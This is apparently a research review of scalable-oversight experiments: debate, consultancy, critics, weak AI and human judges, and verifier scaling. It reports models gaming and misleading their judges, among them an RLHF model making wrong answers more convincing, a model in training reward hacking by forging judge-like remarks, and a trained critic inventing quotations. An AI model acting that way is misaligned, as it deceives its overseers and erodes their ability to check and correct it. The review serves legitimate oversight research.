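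The ten people who worked without AI never saw GPT-4's answer, so it couldn't have biased their research. On average they did no better than the others, but they also lacked GPT-4's correct answers. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer but no research questions. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but if the pattern is real, seeing the answer pulled people towards GPT-4's score, which helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest.

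Experience in medicine or law made no significant difference, but the analysis was poorly suited to finding one. It tested whether each kind of experience improved people's results on all four subjects together, and a nurse's experience may well help with surgery without helping with Lojban.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to simple methods and two-option questions, and are little guide to the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and expert judges might be less prone to confirmation bias. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model would probably write better research questions, though its accuracy would also be harder to beat. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

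### Assistants that are better at persuading

The assistants in these experiments mostly hadn't been trained on approval from the people who judged their answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, because the model learns to exploit evaluators' weaknesses. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but people approved of its answers only slightly more often, or less often. On the question-answering task, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure.

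A critic could also earn high ratings for complaints that merely sound expert if its raters had no way to check them. CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings too, but the contractors could use the hidden bugs to tell whether it had found a real problem.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people resist false arguments mainly when they already know the truth. When people were unsure of their answer, AI models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. The models had relatively less success arguing for a falsehood with people who were already confident of the truth. This protects people in few cases, because only about 12% of their first answers were both confident and right. They gave 21% of first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

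Those people were talking to a single assistant, and persuasiveness may have a different effect when the assistant has an opponent. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, a more persuasive assistant arguing alone made the judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because greater skill helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer. People may also benefit from debates between much newer models, since Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that human judges corrected their own mistakes after debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

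## Which weaker AI judges gain from a critic or a debate?

AI judges are better suited than people to finding the minimum competence a judge needs, because researchers can put the same thousands of questions to weaker and stronger judges. Developers already train models on other models' verdicts, so the results also matter in their own right. Some weaker judges gain a lot from a critic or a debate, some gain nothing and a few get worse. A judge's own skill at the task only roughly predicts which will happen.

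### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes an early broad test of debate. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated nine sets of two-choice questions before judges of different strengths: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. For three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, much like the hidden stories in experiments with people. For the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

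On questions about an article the judge couldn't see, three of the four judges did better with a debate than alone. The exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest. All four did best when they were given the article, so Gemma could apparently find an answer in a text but not in an argument about the text.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and the change for Pro 1.0 could be chance. Gemma 7B and Pro 1.5 did worse with debate than without it. The paper attributes this to Gemma being too weak to learn much from the debates and Pro 1.5 having little to learn from copies of itself. If so, debate would help only judges of intermediate ability. This is plausible, but the evidence is GPT-3.5's modest gain (p = 0.037), and one such result among four judges could easily be luck.

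In the same experiment, the weaker judges were less accurate when an opponent argued against the assistant, because they rejected too many right answers. When a single assistant could choose which answer to defend, it chose the right one on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and judges mostly agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent arguing the other side, judges caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. When an assistant is right 84% of the time, a judge has to reject its wrong answers at more than five times the rate of its right ones for the rejections to improve accuracy.

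Lack of practice may be part of the problem. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict didn't help, and sometimes made them worse. The paper suggests that the weaker judges may have relied on their own reasoning in place of better reasoning in the debate.

### Five pairs of models

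Elasky and colleagues changed the set-up so that no model had to defend an answer it judged wrong. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a program for a competition problem or solved a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. In the consultancy, the proposer then defended its answer. In the debate, another copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the proposer. A weaker model read the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was right.

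Because a judge who accepts everything can still score well on accuracy, Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's handling of right and wrong answers. For right answers, let *c* be the number the judge accepts, *m* the number it rejects by mistake, and *w* the number of wrong answers it accepts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + m + w}$$

The same formula, with right and wrong swapped, gives a score for wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts every answer scores 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

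The table shows how much higher each judge's macro-F1 was with a debate than with a consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict. Both columns give ranges because the judge sometimes saw full speeches and sometimes only the opening material.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic |
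|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The other two changes could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a real gain of a few points.

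Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and still gained 14 points, so a judge doesn't need to be able to do the task to benefit. But among the three judges of code, the only one that gained was also the best programmer, which would fit a threshold in skill at the task. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiment, that debate helped when the judge was "above a capabilities threshold". In their paper, they more cautiously attribute the difference to whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked what the critic said.

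Most of the benefit came from accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 18.3% of all the answers it judged after a consultancy and 8.3% after a debate. Opus 4.5 instead rejected many right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve itself when it had no speeches to read, and a critic that agreed with the proposer helped it accept them.

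### Is the judge doing more than copying the critic?

The critic's agreement or disagreement is a verdict that a judge could copy. The deference baseline is the accuracy of a judge that always does so, which equals the critic's accuracy and can be calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues publish.

| Judge | Judge with only the answer | Critic | Judge after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
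| Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

The three judges that gained from debate finished within three points of their critics. Opus 4.5 did best relative to its critic, but it led by only three of about 120 puzzles. These judges clearly met the minimum for gain but showed little sign of meeting the minimum for added value. They nearly always checked, so they may have corrected some of the critic's mistakes and made a similar number of their own.

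The gpt-oss-20B judge was already more accurate than its critic, and copying the critic would have lowered its accuracy by three to four points. The judge beat the deference baseline with or without the debate, although it looks like a failure in the first table because debate didn't help it.

In theory, a critic can be useful without being more accurate than the judge. If it makes different mistakes and gives reasons the judge can test, the judge can accept its good objections and ignore the rest. One of the gpt-oss debates shows how a judge can fail to use a good objection. The critic pointed out that a program would fail on an input of zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly wrote that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Following three short lines of code would have shown that the critic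 was right.

Qwen3.5-35B did much better at judging a program that had to build a tree, a branching network in which each point below the top one hangs from another. The program received the number of points and the required total of their subtree sizes, where a point's subtree includes the point itself and every point below it. Three points need a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program accepted requests for 3 or 4. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples that came with the problem, added a trivial one, and declared the program correct. After the critic explained that *n* points need a total of at least 2*n* − 1, the judge worked out the limit for itself, tried three points with a total of 3, and saw the error. The check required only counting and following a few steps, but the judge would not have known to make it without the critic.

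A judge's own checking can also mislead it. In another debate, Qwen3.5-35B overruled a proposer and a critic who both correctly considered a program sound, because it thought it had found a bug that the line above made impossible. Its instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and test the program independently may have encouraged this. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, the judge did better in consultancies and about the same in debates, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The lower figure is probably the fairer estimate for this pair. The gpt-oss judge, however, tended to do worse without the instructions.

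The figures for checking also need caution. Claude Opus decided from the transcripts whether each judge had done its own work, and no human reviewed a sample of its decisions. A few misread transcripts can't explain the fall in the gpt-oss judge's rate from 67–82% to 16–31%. But the rates cover only correct verdicts and don't measure how well the judges checked.

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. After a consultancy, the stronger judge's macro-F1 was 0.805 and the weaker judge's was 0.692. After a debate, the scores were 0.837 and 0.833, respectively. Adding a critic thus eliminated almost all of the difference between the judges, and the stronger judge gained much less from it.

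### One critique, and a test before using it

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first critique. For the three pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the proposer's answer and the first critique, with no significant difference in macro-F1. The rebuttals moved 104 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, without making it noticeably more accurate. On the code problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't significantly help Qwen3.5-35B, and it made Qwen3-4B worse.

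A developer who only needs verdicts could therefore save money by asking for an answer, one critique and a judgment. Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit first, in which the developer takes a small set of answers whose correctness is known and compares the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone. If the critic is more accurate, the developer runs some short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections or only repeats them.

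The audit takes little effort and would have given the right prediction for all five pairs, though the idea for it came from those same pairs. It also needs an answer key, so it can't directly cover work that nobody can mark. If the audit shows that the critic is much better than the judge, a developer might ask why the judge is needed. The best reason is that the critic may not stay honest, but auditing an honest critic doesn't show whether the judge would notice if it became dishonest.

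Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. A measure unrelated to debate would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. The two pairs that failed fell short on both counts, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Elasky and colleagues call the result a well-supported hypothesis about their own set of models.

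### Letting the experts settle it between themselves

If a judge is too weak to decide between two experts, the experts could try to agree first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using two AI consultants that had given different answers to a very hard exam question. In the debate, each consultant had to defend its answer to the end. In disagreement resolution, they looked for the "crux", the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn. After up to five turns, a much weaker model read the discussion and answered the question.

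The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. These results are averages over three sets of questions, both pairs and both judges.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
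| *No judge: the better consultant's first answer* | *64.6%* |

Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which exactly one consultant was right, so picking a consultant at random would be correct 50% of the time. These judges therefore did no better than chance after a debate. They did better when the consultants had argued separately, without answering each other.

Disagreement resolution raised accuracy by 12.9 points over debate, but the judge contributed almost nothing to this. The consultants nearly always reached agreement, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The published accuracies imply that more than 200 of those shared answers were wrong. The judge therefore did little to verify the consensus, although Jiang and colleagues describe that as its role. A program that copied the agreed answer, with no ability to evaluate it, would have scored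 about the same.

The outcome depends instead on whether the consultants persuade each other of the truth. On the GPQA questions, the judges were more accurate after these discussions than the better consultant was in its first answers, so the consultants seem to have learned from each other. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 had been right in 63.6% of its disagreements with GPT-4o, but after they talked, the judges scored only about 38%. Claude had evidently given up many of its right answers.

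The paper includes a theorem that for a weak enough judge, disagreement resolution is at least as good as debate. The reasoning is simple if one assumes that the judge adopts every consensus. Let *q* be the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute, *r* the share of consensuses that are right, and *d* the share of discussions that end without one. Then

$$\text{accuracy with debate} = q, \qquad \text{accuracy with resolution} = (1-d)\,r + d\,q$$

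Resolution is better whenever *r* is greater than *q*. A judge with no skill has a *q* of one half, so it does better with resolution if the consultants agree on the truth more often than on a falsehood. As the judge improves, *q* rises. In this experiment *r* was a little over 60%, so a judge who could pick the right debater more often than that should have done better with a debate. This fits the results when Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge of GPT-4o and Claude. The weakest judge on each set of questions did 6.3 points better with resolution on average, while the two stronger ones did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse.

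The theorem assumes that the consultants' confidence matches how often they are right, and the method assumes that they follow instructions and reason honestly. If they share a false belief, or cooperate to mislead the judge, the judge will adopt whatever they agree on. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that debate is vulnerable to dishonest models too. But debate is at least meant to handle dishonest models, whereas resolution removes the opponent who might have objected. Jiang and colleagues also left out questions on which both consultants started with the same wrong answer, because there was no disagreement to resolve, so the results don't reflect these shared errors.

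### People and models reading the same kind of debate

Neither of these experiments included human judges, but Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and thousands from models, all about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one of them false. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them.

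The 507 people were split across more than one experiment. The percentages imply that 92 of them judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about. Before reading the debate, 41.3% (38 people) were right, and afterwards 57.6% (53 people) were. Of the roughly 80 who questioned a single consultant, 51.3% were right before and 48.8% after, although they became more confident.

The rise with debate is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The group's starting score was also unusually low, so some of the rise could be a return to the average. Two other groups of people who read a debate before discussing it with others also became more accurate, rising from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, which suggests that a return to the average isn't the whole explanation. Neither of these rises is significant by itself, but the three groups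 combined went from about 48% to 59%, which is hard to explain by chance.

The models started from a very different position, as the table shows for judges that the researchers had not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
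| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline after a debate are statistically significant. Gemma, which is small enough to run on a laptop, answered most of the questions correctly without help, but its accuracy fell to chance after a debate between much stronger models. It was below the minimum competence at which a debate does no harm. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been below it too, and it did significantly worse after a consultancy.

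Carro and colleagues think that people gained more partly because they had more to learn. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had fewer mistakes to correct. The contrast between people and models looks less sharp when gains are measured as the percentage of errors removed. Debate reduced people's errors by 28% and GPT-5.2's by 37%. It may be more accurate to say that debate helped some people and some models than that it helps only people.

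But a low starting score isn't enough to produce a gain. In another version, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered their average accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points from debates and GPT-4o gained 7, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Models assigned a false belief rarely gave it up. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so most often, but its accuracy in these cases rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Unlike people, whose mistaken beliefs were their own, the models may just have been following instructions when they kept an assigned belief. The instructions told them to answer from that point of view, but also to change their minds if the reasons were good enough.

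The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to Opus 4.5 to learn from it and Gemma was too far below it, which would match the pattern in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it started with almost exactly the same score as Sonnet 4 and improved. People don't fit it either if they are further below the debaters than Gemma is, although a person who knows less than Gemma about mirror-image bacteria may still be much better at following an argument.

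Whatever explains the difference, the human judges were far from adding value. Every model in the table except Gemma was right at least 84% of the time before reading the debate, so a person who copied any of those models would have scored far above 57.6%. This comparison, like any that uses the deference baseline, assumes the model is honest. Still, if the task had been to decide which statements were true, the human judges would have been the weakest part of the arrangement.

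### Several judges instead of one

A group of judges may be competent even when its members are not. Carro and colleagues combined the human judgments into group votes, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was a useful signal because people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right about 74% of the time. People who discussed the debate with each other did not become more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

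Panels of AI judges, some with a true belief and some with a false one, did not gain significantly from the debates. The effect of deliberation depended on which models were on the panel. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% for seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, but rose from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven drawn from five models. Forcing three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

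In three-member panels of Claude copies, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models, judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the truth than away from it. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not fully explain the result. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between panels of three and seven, which is about what one would expect if copies of a model share their blind spots.

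### Training a model under a weaker judge

In all these experiments, the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. Training would reward them for winning, which changes what the judge has to cope with. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using verdicts from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge, which stayed the same throughout, could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

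Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking). Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks made to look as if the judge or a critic had written them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge stayed accurate for much longer when it had a critic that trained alongside the model. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers used the answer key instead of a judge. The model trained with the critic also stayed near its best accuracy, while the model trained without one declined. That stability probably matters more than the small two-point gain, because developers without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

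The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The model learned to exploit this judge faster. A critic helped, and a critic followed by a rebuttal from the model helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic alone. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals barely helped, but their critics had not been trained to win. Under the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solution had misread the problem. A rebuttal lets the model answer these claims, although the rebuttals in this experiment also contained accusations and text in capital letters.

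The critics in the five pairs of models could agree with a good answer, so judges did well to follow them. This experiment instead rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reject the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct work. A judge that copied the trained critic would therefore reject nearly everything. The judge has to assess the objections, so it needs more competence than a judge with a cooperative critic.

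In a further test, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic, for the critic to learn from them. Either would be a limit in the judge, since the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

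## How does the ability to check change as models become more capable?

More capable models are usually better at checking work, and most of the evidence suggests that this ability improves gradually. A few results seem to show a threshold below which a model can't check at all, although some of these depend on how researchers measured the ability. But solvers improve too, and their remaining mistakes are harder to find, so a judge that doesn't improve becomes worse at finding them. Most of these results come from judges working without a critic or an opponent, so they describe the ability that assistance has to build on.

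### Fifteen models marking one another's work

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models both solve problems and check solutions. The smallest was a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and the best known was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each model tried every problem 64 times. The share of attempts it got right measures its solving skill, and the average share across all the models measures how easy a problem is. Each model then checked a sample of solutions from all the models, reasoning about each one and calling it correct or incorrect without an answer key.

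A verifier's true positive rate is the share of right solutions it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions it rejects. Zhou and colleagues average the two to get balanced accuracy, on which a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%. Across all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with solving skill. Separating the problems by difficulty gave three different patterns.

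| Problems | Share of attempts that succeeded | How checking changed with the verifier's solving skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Levelled off near 65% in mathematics, flat in the other subjects |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rose steadily |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rose steadily until the verifier solved about 90%, then jumped |

The ability to check rose steadily but slowly as models solved more problems. In one range of medium-difficulty mathematics problems, a model that solved about half of them had a balanced accuracy of about 70% in checking. Qwen3-32B, which solved about 80%, reached only 75%.

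The jump on easy problems probably comes from the upper limit of the solving score rather than a real threshold. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy at checking solutions differed by about ten points. Once two models solve everything, their solving scores can't show which is better at noticing a subtle mistake in someone else's work.

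The flat line on hard problems is more difficult to interpret. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable checking requires a high level of solving skill, which none of their models had on these problems. Even the best solved no more than about 60%. If they are right, there is a threshold of skill for reliable checking, but the experiment can't confirm it because no model was above it.

### Checking by solving

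Difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers accepted correct solutions, and had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one given, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. In the hard group, GPT-4o's reasoning contained this kind of mistake in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections. Zhou and colleagues also cite *No free labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), in which judges' performance depended heavily on whether they could answer the question themselves. A judge given a correct reference answer would not have to solve the problem, but someone would have to know the answer first.

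A verifier that checks solutions only by solving the problem itself can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options, A is right, and the verifier always picks B or C, each half the time. It rejects every solution with the answer A. It rejects a solution with the answer B only when it picked C, which is half the time. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues attribute some verifiers' scores below 50% on hard reasoning problems to this effect.

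The same reasoning gives a minimum for this kind of checking. If the verifier picks the right one of *m* options with probability *p*, and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong ones, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,p + 1 - \frac{1-p}{m-1}\right]$$

This is above one half exactly when *p* is greater than 1/*m*, so the verifier only has to solve the problem more often than someone guessing.

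Solving and comparing should also give a balanced accuracy of at least about *p*, because a verifier whose own answer is right will accept the right solutions and reject the wrong ones. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of those medium mathematics problems but had a balanced accuracy of only 75%. These are rounded averages, so the comparison is rough, but the model might have done better by solving each problem before seeing the proposed solution and then comparing answers. If so, reading a plausible solution made its judgments less accurate. Berger and colleagues found something similar with people, who did better as tiebreakers when they couldn't see the AI's verdict.

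### Better solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch

The solver's skill mattered most for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the solvers only on problems that every one of them sometimes got wrong, so easier problems can't explain the fall. The similarity between the two Qwen models might explain part of it, since other researchers have found that models are particularly good at checking other families' work, but nearly every verifier showed the same trend.

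Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, got simple sums wrong or never gave a final answer. Strong solvers made fewer of these mistakes. They were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

This drop in the rate can matter more for a judge than its size suggests. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of right solutions from both solvers. Its rejection ratio would fall from 13.6 (0.68 divided by 0.05) to 3.4. When a solver is right 80% of the time, a judge needs a ratio above 4 to do better than accepting everything. The model could therefore be a useful check on the weaker solver but slightly worse than no check on the stronger one.

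A better verifier didn't help much with strong solvers either. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong solutions, then picked one of the rest at random. With strong solvers, both verifiers raised accuracy by at most ten points, and the difference between them was small. GPT-4o was most useful with solvers of low to medium skill. On one group of mathematics problems, its filtering reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

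Newer models have surpassed all of these. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict. They also caught fewer errors as solvers improved, although the decline looked smaller.

A judge can also rank models in the wrong order when they are better than it is. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and marks two other models by its own answers. Both models get the same 80 right, but the first gets 5 more right and the second gets 10 more. The judge marks those extra right answers as mistakes and marks any mistake it shares as correct, so it gives the first model 95 and the second 90. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the better models correctly answer every question the judge does.

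Developers can correct for such bias by having experts mark some of the answers. But Dorner and colleagues also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at most halve the number of expert marks needed. If measuring a model's accuracy to a given precision takes 1,000 expert marks, developers would still need at least 500, however many of the judge's verdicts they added. The theorem applies to estimates of a model's average score and doesn't establish whether the judge can catch a particular error.

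### Models too weak to check at all

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the generator-verifier gap by how much a model gains from checking its own work. A model wrote 128 answers to each question, scored them, and kept the ones it scored highest. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the answers it kept and all the answers it wrote.

The smallest models mostly gained nothing from checking their own answers on mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. Song and colleagues conclude that self-checking needs a minimum ability to follow instructions and reason. How the researchers obtained the scores also mattered. In one comparison, Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters gained less than one point when it wrote out a justification and a score, but 3.4 points when the researchers instead used the probability it gave to the word "Correct". The model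 apparently had some ability to recognise right answers that it couldn't express in a written review.

Among larger models, the gap in percentage points didn't grow consistently with the computing power used in training. The relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room left for improvement, did grow with some ways of checking, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power. The two measures can move in opposite directions. A model that improves from 40% to 46% by checking gains six points, which is a tenth of the room it had left, while one that improves from 90% to 92% gains only two points, but that is a fifth of the room it had left.

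The effect of model size was sharper on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where only models of about 70 billion parameters gained much from checking their own solutions. These puzzles are easy to check, because each number has to appear once in every row, column and box. Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1% of the puzzles and gained nothing from checking, while the version with 72 billion solved 8.8% and reached about 26% by checking. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku, and that these models couldn't work out how to apply the rules. If they are right, a judge must be able not only to state the rule for a single step but also to apply it reliably across the whole grid.

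These models dated from 2024 or earlier and had not been further trained to act as assistants. More recent results suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to where such a minimum lies. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 models could judge whether a piece of work met one stated requirement, such as that a coding assistant avoid revealing its hidden instructions. The work was either a long research report or the full record of a coding task, and the coding records were about seven times longer. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

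| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, was close to chance on the reports, while a 2026 model of nearly the same size was right 88% of the time. None of the 18 models scored between 52% and 85% on the reports, so the results don't show whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually. The scores were more evenly spread on the longer coding records.

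The best judges did about as well as people. The human scores may be somewhat inflated, because the answer key came from the human annotators' verdicts, after the researchers had resolved disagreements among them. The task also resembles the work left for a judge who has a good critique, since someone else has already decided what to look for.

### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

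Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions, where models gained less than one point by checking their answers. This is what one might expect if a model has either learned a fact or hasn't. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can recognise a fact before they can state it. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as which drug cures a made-up disease. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

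Every model learned to judge candidate answers before it could produce the answer. At some points in training, it judged them well above chance but could almost never name the cure. Further training on unrelated facts damaged its ability to produce answers more than its ability to check them.

The two results may be compatible. In Song and colleagues' experiment, models checked answers they had written themselves, and a model with a false belief is likely both to write the false answer and to approve it. Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers that the models had not written. They also tested the models partway through learning, when the gap appears.

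They saw the same sequence when they tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The facts were stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, and people write about some of these much more than others. When a fact had too little coverage, the models could neither state nor check it. With more coverage, they could check it but not state it, and with enough they could do both. The models never fully reached the last stage on lottery numbers. So there does seem to be a minimum competence for checking, but it applies to each fact separately, and a very capable model can be below it on an obscure fact.

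Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version. The models stopped giving the old answer, but they marked both the old and new answers as correct. A judge like this would appear up to date when asked a question but would still approve work based on the old fact.

### An overseer and an opponent that both improve

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, build a lower threshold into their model of oversight. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and rate both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

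$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. A player's rating in a particular game, *E*, depends on its general capability, *g*, for which Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers:

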